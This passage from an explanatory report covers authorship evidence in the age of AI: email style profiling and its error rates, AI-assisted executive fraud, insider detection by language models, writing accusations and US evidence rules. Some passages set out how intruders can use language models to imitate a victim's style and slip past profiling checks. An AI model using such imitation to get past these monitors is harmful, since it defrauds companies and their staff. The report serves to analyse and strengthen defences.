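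A classifier compares an employee's past emails with an equal number by colleagues and outsiders to learn which habits set her apart. If nobody in the office sends email on Sundays, the classifier gives little weight to her not doing so. When a new email doesn't fit her profile, the system holds it and sends a code to a device she owns, such as her phone. If she enters the code, the email goes out and becomes part of her profile. Otherwise, the system discards it.

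Stringhini and Thonnard tested the system on about 126,000 emails by 148 people at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The table shows the average results for employees with short histories of sent mail and for those with long ones.

| Emails already sent | Genuine emails wrongly held | Wrongly held when the system used wording alone | Other people's emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|
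| 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 22% | 90% |
| 8,000 | 1 in 58 | 9.8% | 96% |

Wording alone did badly because half of the Enron emails were shorter than 100 words. Stringhini and Thonnard cite earlier research that put the minimum for reliable identification at about 250 words, and 78% of the emails were shorter than that.

They also took 546 targeted fraud emails that a security company's filters had missed, and put each Enron employee's name on them. The system caught about 90% when the employee had sent at least 1,000 emails. But the fraudsters wrote these emails to deceive other companies, so some may have stood out because they dealt with unfamiliar business.

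Duman, Kalkan Cakmakci and colleagues (2016), in *EmailProfiler*, moved the check to the recipient's computer, so people can use it even if the sender's employer has installed nothing. Their software needs about 50 earlier emails from a sender. It combines 199 measures of the wording with 23 others, many of them from the email's technical header.

Twenty computer scientists and bioinformaticians at one university ran the software on their own email. Its accuracy averaged 93% across 215 sender profiles, ranging from 67% to 100%. (The paper's conclusion gives an average of 98%, which seems inconsistent with its detailed results.) Duman and colleagues don't give a separate false-positive rate. If the error rate were the same for genuine emails and those written by other people, the software would wrongly flag about 7% of genuine ones.

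### Three hundred false alerts a day

Even a low error rate produces many false alerts when a large organisation checks all its mail. Suppose a company's 10,000 staff each send 30 messages a day. A system that wrongly flags 0.1% of these 300,000 genuine messages would raise 300 false alerts a day.

Suppose also that intruders send three messages a day from hijacked accounts and the system catches 90% of them. The security team would get an average of 2.7 real alerts a day, or about one in 112 alerts. If each alert took ten minutes to investigate, the false ones would take 50 hours a day.

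At IdentityMailer's rate of 1 in 58, the company would get about 5,200 false alerts a day. Stringhini and Thonnard did not expect a security team to read them all, so their system sends the employee a code to enter. She would have to do this about once every two days. At a rate of 1 in 12, she would enter two or three codes a day, and someone so used to codes might read one out to a caller who claimed to need it.

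In this design, a change of style only triggers a stronger check of the message. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because a false alarm takes a few seconds of the employee's time and doesn't lead to an accusation.

Scoring fewer messages also reduces false alerts. If 50 of the 300,000 messages ask for a payment or a change of bank details, a system that scores only those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of them will raise one false alert a day. But staff could confirm all 50 by phone, and the company would then not need the style score.

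### When impostors and honest staff both use AI

Stringhini and Thonnard tested whether an intruder could get past IdentityMailer by imitating his victim. They altered the data for the fraud emails to match how often the victim used her 20 most common words, and to show the emails going to her most frequent contact at her busiest hour. Only about 8% more of the emails got past the system. For 43% of the employees, imitation made the fraud easier to detect. The intruder can read his victim's mail but not everyone else's, so he doesn't know which of her habits are unusual and may exaggerate ones that don't matter.

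A language model can copy many habits at once, so it doesn't need to identify the unusual ones. How much this weakens profiling depends on how good the imitation is. Of the six models that imitated Amazon reviewers, only Gemini 3 Pro often passed, largely by copying whole sentences. An intruder in the manager's mailbox could copy sentences from the many emails there. Stringhini and Thonnard suggested checking any email whose measurements are identical to an earlier one's, but that would not catch a new email containing a few old sentences.

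Honest employees who start drafting with AI cause false alarms, because their genuine emails no longer match their profiles. IdentityMailer had a similar problem with executives whose assistants wrote for them. Stringhini and Thonnard suggested learning a separate profile for each person who writes from the account. A company could do the same for an employee's AI drafts, but an intruder who used the same model would probably match that profile too.

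The table continues the example of the 10,000 staff, with invented figures. The system catches 90% of intruders' messages without imitation, but 30% when intruders imitate a staff member's style. Staff draft a tenth of their messages with AI, and the system wrongly flags 5% of those drafts.

| Who uses AI | False alerts a day | Intruders' messages caught, out of three | Share of alerts that are real |
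|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 2.7 | 1 in 112 |
| Intruders only | 300 | 0.9 | 1 in 334 |
| Staff only | 1,770 | 2.7 | 1 in 657 |
| Both | 1,770 | 0.9 | 1 in 1,968 |

With these figures, honest staff disrupt the system more than intruders do. A company could raise the alert threshold or let the profiles adapt to AI drafts, but either change would let more impostors through.

### Executive impersonation in 2026

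The largest recent frauds did not depend on copying anyone's writing style. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails that posed as messages from senior executives, nearly 88% of them sent to people in the United States. Each told a company's accounts staff to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000, supposedly from the software company ServiceNow. A forged exchange below the invoice showed the executive and ServiceNow's president discussing the purchase.

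The fraudsters put the executive's name in the sender and reply fields, but the addresses belonged to unrelated domains. They had registered a domain resembling ServiceNow's on 31 July, only days before. Microsoft also points out that the forwarded messages lacked the usual header details and that the instructions in the exchange contradicted one another.

Microsoft thinks the fraudsters used generative AI to build the template because its hidden code was unusually uniform and full of explanatory comments, but says it can't tell from these features how much of the content AI produced. Smalley (2026) repeats that caveat in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* but still presents the campaign as a sign that fraudsters increasingly use AI.

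Microsoft describes invoices personalised with each company's and executive's name, but no attempt to copy how an executive writes. The covering message was a short, plain approval, so a style profile would have little to measure. IdentityMailer would not have checked these emails, because it covers only mail sent from employees' own accounts. Fraud on this scale can be profitable without good imitation. If one email in 100,000 had produced a payment, the campaign would have brought in about $500,000.

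In an indictment made public in November 2026, US prosecutors allege that three people stole more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The three allegedly asked employees to help with a confidential transaction, used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice or image on calls, then told the employees to contact lawyers at large international firms and impersonated those lawyers too.

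CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the accused targeted thousands of companies. ABC News lists six losses, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. In early November, the three were awaiting extradition and had not been tried. Neither report mentions imitation of anyone's writing style. An employee who doubted an email and was reassured by a familiar voice on the phone would have been relying on a voice that AI had forged.

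Proofpoint, which sells email security, makes the strongest claim that AI is defeating behavioural checks. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) reports its argument. Attackers used to give themselves away to filters by reusing templates, writing awkwardly and making requests that didn't fit the conversation. AI now gives them fluent text, a matching style and a different message for every recipient. Proofpoint concludes that filters should examine what a message tries to make the recipient do, not whether it looks unusual.

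Its main example is an attacker who contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each enquiry came from a different account, concerned a different property and used different words, but every conversation ended with an invitation to a video meeting. In one, the link passed through a genuine Google address to an unrelated site.

The example shows that profiling doesn't protect a business that has to answer strangers, but not that profiles of known colleagues have stopped working. The agents had never heard from these senders, so there was no earlier behaviour to compare against and no style to imitate.

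Proofpoint also has a commercial interest in the argument. In March 2026 it announced a new security product based on detecting intent (Proofpoint, 2026). A sales brief from the same year advertises software that spots subtle changes in how a customer's staff communicate, so the company evidently still sees some value in analysing behaviour.

In 2025 the FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, which is fraud through impersonated or hijacked business email, with losses of about $3.05 billion, according to FBI figures quoted by The Hacker News. The bureau separately counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $900 million. Neither count measures how often a fraudster imitated a particular person's writing.

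### Insiders

An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation who misuses it. Her messages match her profile because she wrote them, so a system that looks for impostors won't flag them. Text analysis can only look for other signs, such as growing resentment or an email that sends company information to a private address.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, March 2026) tested how well ten language models could pick out suspects and then investigate them in a simulation of 51 days at a small company. Only 106 of the benchmark's 2,904 records of sign-ins, file copying, phone calls, emails and other activity relate to a threat. One employee carelessly puts a password in shared code, one is disgruntled and one is stealing data.

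All ten identified both the disgruntled employee and the thief. (Flynt left the careless employee out of the main scores because a separate scan looks for passwords.) Most of the evidence against the thief was in the activity records, which showed files being copied in bulk at night, compressed, and moved to cloud storage or a removable drive over several days.

Tone helped less. All ten models detected the change when the disgruntled employee became passive-aggressive in the company's chat, but two missed it when the thief wrote in a deliberately neutral way. Detection may have been easier for the other eight than for a real investigator, because their instructions described the behaviours to look for.

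The models differed greatly in how many innocent people they flagged. In a period before anyone had done anything wrong, most flagged one of 48 employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. Even a rate of one in 48 would flag about 200 innocent people in a company of 10,000.

Tone would produce many more false alarms if a company used it alone. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 staff sound resentful in a given month and five are stealing data. Even if software recognised resentment perfectly, at least 99% of the people it flagged would not be thieves, and it would miss any thief who stayed polite.

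Eight of the ten models also called a victim suspicious or a likely threat. The thief had phoned the victim, a colleague, and minutes later somebody signed in to his account from a home internet connection with an unfamiliar computer. All ten models connected the sign-in to the call, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him.

Opus 4.6 cleared him by comparing the strange session with his usual ones. He normally signed in from a phone and confirmed the sign-in with a notification or text message, and his ordinary work continued that day. The benchmark covers one invented company and three insiders, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the result is a good reason to treat an alert about an employee's account as a possible crime against that employee.

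### Remote workers under false identities

US authorities have warned since 2022 that North Korean IT workers get remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. Style profiling is poorly suited to this kind of fraud because the employer has no writing by the real person to compare with the new hire's. The employer builds the profile from the impostor's own emails, so his later messages match it.

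Style could still help if one person attends the interview and another does the work, since the second person's messages may differ from the written answers in the application. But an applicant may have used AI for the application and not for chat, so a difference would only be a reason to ask questions. The employee's sign-in locations, his devices and the address where the company sent his laptop are likely to be better evidence.

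A video call is not enough to confirm someone's identity. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that senior staff at a telecommunications company's American subsidiary hid an employee's departure in 2020 and, until May 2025, had his salary paid into an account they controlled. When the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, they allegedly recruited someone to impersonate him. The department then asked for a video call, and the impostor allegedly used AI to appear with the former employee's face. It would have been harder for the impostor to pass an in-person meeting at an office or answer a former colleague's questions about their work together.

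### Leak inquiries

If an employer gives a language model an anonymous message and a list of staff after a leak and asks who wrote it, the model may name an innocent employee when the real source is a contractor who isn't on the list. Nobody has published an error rate for using a model on office staff in this way.

The style of a leaked internal memo points to its author, not the person who leaked it. Only a covering note could contain the leaker's own words, and it may be too short to test or may have been written by a chatbot.

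Access records usually narrow the search for a leaker much more than a style test does. Suppose 200 people opened a leaked file, each equally likely to have written the note that came with it, and a style test matches 90% of genuine writers and 5% of others. About ten innocent people would match, so someone who matches has about an 8% chance of having written the note. If the records then show that only four of the 200 copied the file to an outside account, and the leaker must be one of them, someone who matches among those four has about an 86% chance of having written it.

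Even 86% is too low to justify firing someone, since it would be wrong about one time in seven. The figure also holds only if nobody imitated a colleague's style to frame her. An investigator should therefore look for evidence of what each suspect did, and not treat a style match as proof.

### Agents that write from an employee's account

When an AI agent answers the manager's email, its behavior can differ from her profile on most measurements at once. It may write in a different style, reply at three in the morning and contact people she has never written to. An intruder would do many of the same things. If the company adds the agent's messages to her profile, the system will stop raising alerts about the agent but will also be less likely to detect an intruder.

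Login records may not help either if the agent uses her password or a shared key. Giving the agent its own identity solves this. The company can then keep a separate profile for the agent, label its messages and prevent it from sending payment instructions.

None of this would expose an agent that passes on bank details from a fraudster's email, because the message would come from the right account in the expected style. Only a check on the payment itself would catch the mistake.

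### Checks that do not depend on style

Sender authentication comes first because software can apply it to every message before anyone reads it. The clerk's mail system should reject forged uses of the company's own domain and warn her when an executive's name appears with an outside address. In Microsoft's August campaign, the name and the address did not match. Sender authentication does not stop lookalike domains or an intruder in the manager's real account.

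Next, the security team can check login and device records to see whether the message came from the manager's usual laptop and location, and whether the sender signed in by her usual method. This can expose an intruder who imitates her writing perfectly. It will not catch a dishonest employee using their own account and computer, or malicious software that sends email from the manager's computer.

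Payment controls apply even when a message looks genuine. A company can require a second person to approve a new bank account, hold the first payment to it for a day and limit how much one employee can send. In general advice on email fraud, Microsoft suggests replacing emailed invoices with a system designed to authenticate payments. No executive should be able to waive these controls for a confidential deal. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* lists urgency and secrecy among the usual signs of a scam. Secrecy also keeps the second approver from hearing about the payment.

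The last check is a call to a number that the clerk already has or finds in the company directory. She should not call a number given in the message or accept an incoming call as confirmation, since the voice may be a copy. If the caller tells her to confirm with a lawyer, she should find the law firm's number herself.

When an email that appears to come from a manager asks an employee to change a supplier's bank details, the employee should call the supplier as well as the manager. The manager may truthfully confirm sending the email without knowing that the new account number belongs to a fraudster.

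## Deciding who answers for a text

If a clerk pays a fraudster because her manager emailed her the fraudster's bank details, the company loses money even though the email is genuine and the signature is valid. Who answers for that loss depends on what each person did with the text.

### Choosing, approving, sending and gaining

A person can choose a text's words, approve them, send them or gain from them. Someone who writes to a friend asking for a loan does all four. In the manager's case, a language model chose the words, she approved and sent them, and the fraudster gained. He committed the crime even though he neither wrote nor sent the email that the clerk received.

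The table separates these roles in four ordinary cases. The last column gives the person who should answer to whoever received the text.

| Text | Chose the words | Approved them | Sent them | Gains | Answers to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostwritten speech | Speechwriter | Politician | Politician | Politician | Politician |
| Letter translated by AI | Letter writer, then the model | Letter writer, who can't read the translation | Letter writer | Letter writer | Letter writer |
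| Email from a manager's assistant | Assistant | Nobody, beyond a general permission | Assistant | Manager or company | Manager or company |
| AI agent's message | Model | Nobody, beyond a general instruction | Agent | Its user or operator | Whoever put the agent to work |

Listeners know that politicians employ speechwriters, so a ghostwritten speech deceives hardly anyone, but a student who hands in a ghostwritten essay deceives the teacher, who reads it to find out what the student can do. Book publishers care about copyright. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) points out that AI-generated work doesn't qualify for it in the United States, so a publisher could pay millions for a novel that anyone may copy. Anyone who objects that somebody else chose the words therefore has to explain why that matters for the text in question.

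Someone who sends a letter translated by an AI model approves words she can't read. The model may turn a polite reminder into a threat she didn't intend, and the recipient can't know that. She chose the translator, so she should correct the letter and make up for any harm. For an important letter, she could ask someone who speaks the language to check it first.

An assistant may send an email that the manager never sees. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, courts in common-law countries generally hold the employer to such an email if the employer's own conduct gave the recipient good reason to think the assistant had authority.

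An AI agent has much the same role as the assistant, except that nobody can sue or dismiss it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

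### Why responsibility should follow approval

The person who approves a text is usually the last one who can stop it, and the recipient relies on it because it carries that person's name. A model can't pay damages or be fired. If using a model excused people from responsibility, anyone with something risky to say would have a reason to let one draft it.

One objection to holding people responsible for every word they approve is that they sometimes approve text they have not read. If a manager glances at an email's subject line and clicks "send", holding her responsible for every word treats the click as a considered decision when it wasn't one.

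Lawyers already follow a rule that partly answers this objection. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. In 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by those cases. Not having read the cases could hardly excuse them, because that was what they had done wrong.

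The rule works for lawyers because they have the training and time to check a citation. It is harsher on an employee who has to approve thirty messages a day, or a junior whose boss tells her to put her name to something. The approver should have to put the matter right whether or not she read the text, but how much blame she deserves depends on what she could reasonably have noticed. Some of the blame belongs to whoever gave her thirty messages to approve. The manager must warn the clerk and help to recover the money, but she did not commit the fraud.

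Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) reports that readers of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* found that chatbots had invented some of its citations. Rosenbaum could have checked them before publication. Mia Ballard's case is less clear. Hachette cancelled the US release of her horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after *The New York Times* showed the publisher what the paper considered evidence of AI writing. As Illingworth recounts in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026), Ballard blames someone she knew and had paid to help with the book before Hachette took it on, when she was publishing it herself. She says this person turned to AI and never told her. If so, she still has to answer to her publisher for the text, but it would be unfair to call her dishonest.

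### Rules that tie a text to a name

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells journals not to list chatbots as authors because a chatbot can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and originality. The people named on the paper have to take that responsibility.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and each paper needs a video of one author explaining the work.

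The video tests whether at least one author understands what she has approved. It does not test who chose the words, which is sensible for a conference that permits AI drafting. However, an author could read out a script that a model wrote, and her co-authors need not appear. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but a committee could not easily arrange them for more than a thousand papers.

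Literary organisations mostly rely on declarations. The Caine Prize for African Writing announced in November that publishers who submit stories and all shortlisted writers must state whether they used AI. Like the statements on Substack, these declarations can be false, but they make the rule clear beforehand, which can prevent part of an argument later.

### Two accusations in 2026

In May 2026 the Commonwealth Short Story Prize named its five regional winners, and the magazine *Granta* published their stories. Readers soon accused Jamir Nazir, the Trinidadian winner for the Caribbean, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", the story that *Granta* asked Claude about. According to Scroll.in, Jenna Russell, a research scientist at Pangram, said that two other regional winners' stories also appeared to be partly or wholly AI-written, but that no winning story from before 2025 did.

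The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, first said that the shortlisted writers had personally stated they used no AI and that it had to operate on a "principle of trust". It then spent a month reviewing the stories. Its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) describes detailed discussions with all the regional winners about how they worked, and an examination of drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. The foundation concluded that nobody had used AI to write the winning stories, and on 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. By then *Granta*, the prize's partner since 2012, had ended the partnership.

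Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University, had no such review. In July 2026, 14 bidders competed at auction for his first crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Minotaur, part of Macmillan, won with a two-book offer that most reports put at more than $2 million. After an editor raised questions about AI, Falade's agents at Europa Content spoke to him again, said that aspects of his account had changed, and withdrew the book.

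The agents told publishers they could no longer authenticate "how the manuscript fully evolved", but they did not say that AI had written the novel. Falade says he used AI only for research, not to write the book. He also says that nobody asked him about AI and that he did not consent to anyone running the book through a detector. The agents say they asked him before the auction and he assured them he had used none.

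Plagiarism Today argues that agents would not give up a commission of at least $300,000 without serious doubts. That is some evidence that the doubts were sincere, but protecting their reputation with publishers could also be reason enough for agents to drop a client who was telling the truth. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that Falade says he has time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. Nobody has published a finding on this material.

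### How to run a fair inquiry

An investigator should first preserve the text exactly as the accused person submitted it, along with the file and any detector report. Writers revise stories and companies update detectors, so the same test may give a different result a month later. If Falade's agents relied on a detector, they have not released its report. According to Illingworth, the reported case against the manuscript consisted of sentences built on "this, not that", odd metaphors and flat prose. Disliking those features is a literary judgment and should not count as evidence of who wrote the text.

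The next step is to put the accusation in writing, with the rule that the person is supposed to have broken. "You used AI" is too vague, because a writer who asked a chatbot about police procedure could honestly answer yes to "Did you use AI?" and no to "Did AI write this?". Falade's agents say he had assured them that AI was not a resource in the "writing or editorial process", and he acknowledges using it for research. That distinction may or may not explain the change in his account, but a precise written question would have made his answer easier to judge.

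Then the investigator asks for drafts, notes and messages, and gives the writer time to find them. People lose files, so missing drafts should count only slightly against someone who had no reason to keep them.

Even many drafts may not satisfy an accuser. In November the agent Sara O'Keefe told colleagues of doubts about *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. In a letter reposted by the Substack writer Schmidt, O'Keefe says Mertens had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but significant doubt remained. Mertens denies using AI. In Quebec, Thélyson Orélien has stopped trying to prove that he wrote his novel without AI, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award, had dropped the book over the AI allegations and separate plagiarism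 claims.

After reading the drafts, the investigator should ask the writer to explain the work. Questions about what she cut, and why, are better than questions about the plot, because anyone can study a finished text beforehand. The investigator has to allow for nerves and for people who write more fluently than they speak, especially in a second language.

The investigator should consider the detector or style result only after that, as one piece of evidence among several. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, where AI wrote one in ten, a flag was right about 92% of the time. Suppose the same is true of entries to a prize, and that 90% of honest writers could produce convincing drafts and explanations, but only 1% of those who used AI could. An honest writer is then 90 times as likely to produce them as one who used AI. If a flagged writer does produce them, and the detector and the interviewer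 make mistakes independently, the probability that AI wrote the entry falls from 92% to about 11%.

The answer depends heavily on the detector's false-positive rate. If the detector wrongly flagged one honest story in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the same drafts and interview would leave the probability at about 92%. Desai and colleagues found rates about that low on their collection of English texts. Nobody has published a rate for Caribbean or Zimbabwean literary fiction, so an outsider can't tell how reliable the Pangram results on the Commonwealth stories are.

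If Pangram's errors were rare and independent, it would be very unlikely to wrongly flag three of the five winners. But the errors may not be independent, since the judges could have favoured a kind of prose that Pangram wrongly flags as AI. The clean results for earlier winners count against that explanation, though those stories had been online for years and Pangram could have been trained on them as examples of human writing. Unlike its critics, however, the foundation has seen the writers' drafts and spoken to the writers.

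The foundation refused to use detectors because of concerns about consent and unpublished work. Those concerns are a good reason not to upload thousands of entries that their writers may want to sell elsewhere, but they were a weaker reason by June, when the winning stories were already on *Granta*'s website. The foundation could have asked the five writers for permission to test their stories, asked them about any story that was flagged, and published its conclusion. Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) notes that Pangram's test of all the winning stories since 2012 went ahead without the authors' express permission.

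Finally, the accused person should see all the evidence and reply before anyone decides. Someone without a stake should make the decision. Both organisations had a stake, since the foundation was judging its own prize and Falade's agents were judging a client whose book they had just sold. An organisation that clears someone should announce it as widely as the accusation spread.

The Caine Prize followed some of these steps in the autumn. After *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classified almost all of Simbarashe Kundizeza's winning story as AI-generated, the organisers interviewed him and analysed the metadata of his drafts. Mutsaka reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (2026) that the organisers called the evidence clear and let the award stand. They did not explain what the metadata showed, so anyone who accepts their decision has to trust them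 as well as Kundizeza.

### What a wrong accusation costs

Most accused writers have no prize committee to back them. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several AI detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). The client paid her for the samples but hired someone else, and attributes the decision to experience and fit.

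McGraw has since changed how she writes. She avoids certain words, has stopped using the dashes she learned in journalism school, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope of seeming human. If many writers do the same, detectors will be run on text altered to get past them, and readers will get worse prose.

In *Your Text Looks Like from GPT*, Anastasiya Karnaukh of the University of Prešov studied online accounts by academics who said that others had mistaken their work for AI output. She argues that this happens partly because universities teach people to write in a uniform, impersonal style, which language models have learned from academic papers. She treats a wrong accusation as an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a source of knowledge, for example by not believing them because of prejudice. The study can't show how often such wrong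 accusations happen, because people who post about an accusation are a selected group and nobody checked their accounts.

Some writers think that accusers pick their targets by race. Falade, who is Black, has said that three Black authors won major book deals this year and that AI suspicions disrupted or ended all three deals. After the allegations against Kundizeza, people on social media asked whether Black authors were facing unfair suspicion. Answering that would require knowing how many manuscripts by Black and white authors publishers tested and how many they questioned, and publishers have not released those figures. The question is still reasonable, because early detectors wrongly flagged most of the essays by non-native speakers in a well-known test, and nobody has measured the error rate of accusations based on a reader's impression.

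Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that editors who suspect a story was written by AI should reject it without accusing the writer. Monthly submissions to his magazine doubled between 2021 and early 2023, to more than 2,000, as chatbots spread. An editor may turn down a story for any reason, so a rejection needs much less proof than a public accusation. However, it gives the writer no chance to reply. An honest writer can send the story to another magazine, but that won't help if every editor uses the same detector and it flags her natural style.

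### When the real author denies it

A politician caught sending an ugly message can now say that a machine wrote it or an impostor sent it. Researchers call the benefit of such a false denial the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw various responses the politician might have given.

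In experiments, politicians who called a report of a scandal misinformation gained support from both their own party and others. This worked better than apologising or saying nothing. It worked against written reports but had little effect when people could watch a video. The experiments predate today's convincing AI video, so that difference may have shrunk. They also concerned public figures, and an employer or a judge can demand records that a voter never sees.

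A denial is easier to judge once it is clear which role the person is denying. If a manager admits sending an employee a threat but says AI wrote it, it is still her threat. If she says someone else used her account, the sign-in and device records are better evidence than the style of the message. It also helps to ask when she first reported the intrusion, though the victim of an intrusion may not know about a message until somebody complains.

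Judges have dealt with both false denials and false evidence. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes (convincing fakes made with AI). The judge found the argument deeply troubling because it would let any famous person disown anything on record. In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a lawsuit after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video as a witness's testimony. Forging a text message takes less skill than faking recordings like these.

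### Authorship evidence in American courts

One question a US federal court asks about a disputed message is whether it is authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it claims. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that party only has to offer enough evidence for a jury reasonably to find the message genuine. The rule lets courts consider a message's contents and internal patterns along with the circumstances, so a familiar style can help to get a text admitted. AI imitation has weakened that kind of support, but phone records and witnesses are as useful as before.

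The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel that drafts changes for the federal courts, has prepared but not approved a new Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a party claiming that AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to meet a threshold. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than today's. A bare denial would not be enough, which would reduce the liar's dividend. But a real victim of impersonation may not be able to afford an expert to provide the initial evidence.

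Courts must also decide whether expert evidence about the message is reliable. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to consider whether the expert's method can be and has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and how widely the relevant field accepts it. Under Rule 702, the party calling the expert must now show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

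The question about errors is the hardest to answer for a style comparison. An expert may know how often the software wrongly matches strangers' writing, but if the defendant claims to have been imitated, the judge needs to know how often it wrongly matches an imitator's. In the published experiments, that rate ranges from almost zero to nearly 100%. An expert who has tested the software only on strangers' writing should say so.

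A likelihood ratio helps an expert claim only what the method can show. She can testify that the match is 18 times as probable if the defendant wrote the message as if a stranger did, but not that the defendant is 18 times as likely as not to be the author, because that also depends on the prior odds. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and Coulthard avoided it at Hodgson's trial.

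These tests assume that an expert is testifying. If a lawyer offers a detector's report through an employee who only ran the software, nobody in court may be able to explain how it reached its answer, and Rule 702 does not clearly apply. The committee drafted Rule 707 to hold such output to the same standards as an expert's opinion. It would cover an AI-text detector's score or a language model's attribution of an anonymous letter, but not a forged message offered as genuine, which falls under the authenticity rules.

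The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses. The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

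In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it. The new version would require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require a party to give its opponent reasonable notice before using such evidence. Commenters who opposed a strict expert requirement had argued that unbiased validation tests could be enough, and an earlier committee report included a similar argument about machine learning that nobody can fully explain. That argument applies quite well to AI-text detectors, because researchers can measure their errors on writing like the text in dispute even if no one can say why a particular essay got its score.

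Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed Rules 707 and 901(c), and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving closer to shelving the project. For now, a lawyer who wants a federal jury to rely on a detector is safest with an expert who can answer questions about the detector's errors.

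## How far to rely on writing whose author is unproven

Few doubtful texts reach an expert or a court. An employer with sixty applications for one small job must decide how much each cover letter should count without knowing who or what wrote it. Hiring is a good place to study such decisions because online job platforms record what applicants wrote, whom the employer chose and how the work turned out.

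### Why a careful letter used to mean something

Every applicant wants to look good, so an employer has reason to doubt whatever applicants choose to present. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence argued that what they present can still separate strong candidates from weak ones if it is easier for the strong ones to acquire or produce. His example was education, but the same reasoning applies to a letter.

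Suppose a strong candidate's work is worth $200 to an employer and a weak candidate's is worth $100. The employer pays $200 to anyone who sends a letter carefully tailored to the job and $100 to everyone else. Writing the letter takes $60 worth of effort for the strong candidate, who understands the job at once, and $120 worth for the weak candidate. She is left with $140 if she writes it and $100 if she doesn't, so she writes it. He would be left with only $80 if he wrote it, so he takes the $100 instead. The employer finds that people who send careful letters do good work, and keeps paying them more.

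If a language model writes the letter for either applicant for $1, both send one, and the employer learns that a careful letter no longer predicts good work. He starts paying everyone the average value. If one applicant in five is strong, the average is $120, so each applicant gets $119 after paying for the letter, compared with $140 before for the strong one and $100 for the weak one. If half the applicants are strong, the average is $150, and even the strong one is better off than before because she no longer spends $60 on a letter. Spence similarly argued that using education as a signal can leave both groups worse off than if nobody signalled.

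A familiar writing style used to be evidence of who wrote a text, because it was much harder for a forger to produce than for the person herself.

### What employers paid for before and after language models

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this theory on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a written proposal. The study covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

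Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how well each proposal fitted its job. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five asked about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the post, and counted double. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. If a proposal was more than 96% identical to another by the same person, it got no points for tailoring. They then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the gap between the model's scores and a human reader's was no larger than the gap between two human readers' scores.

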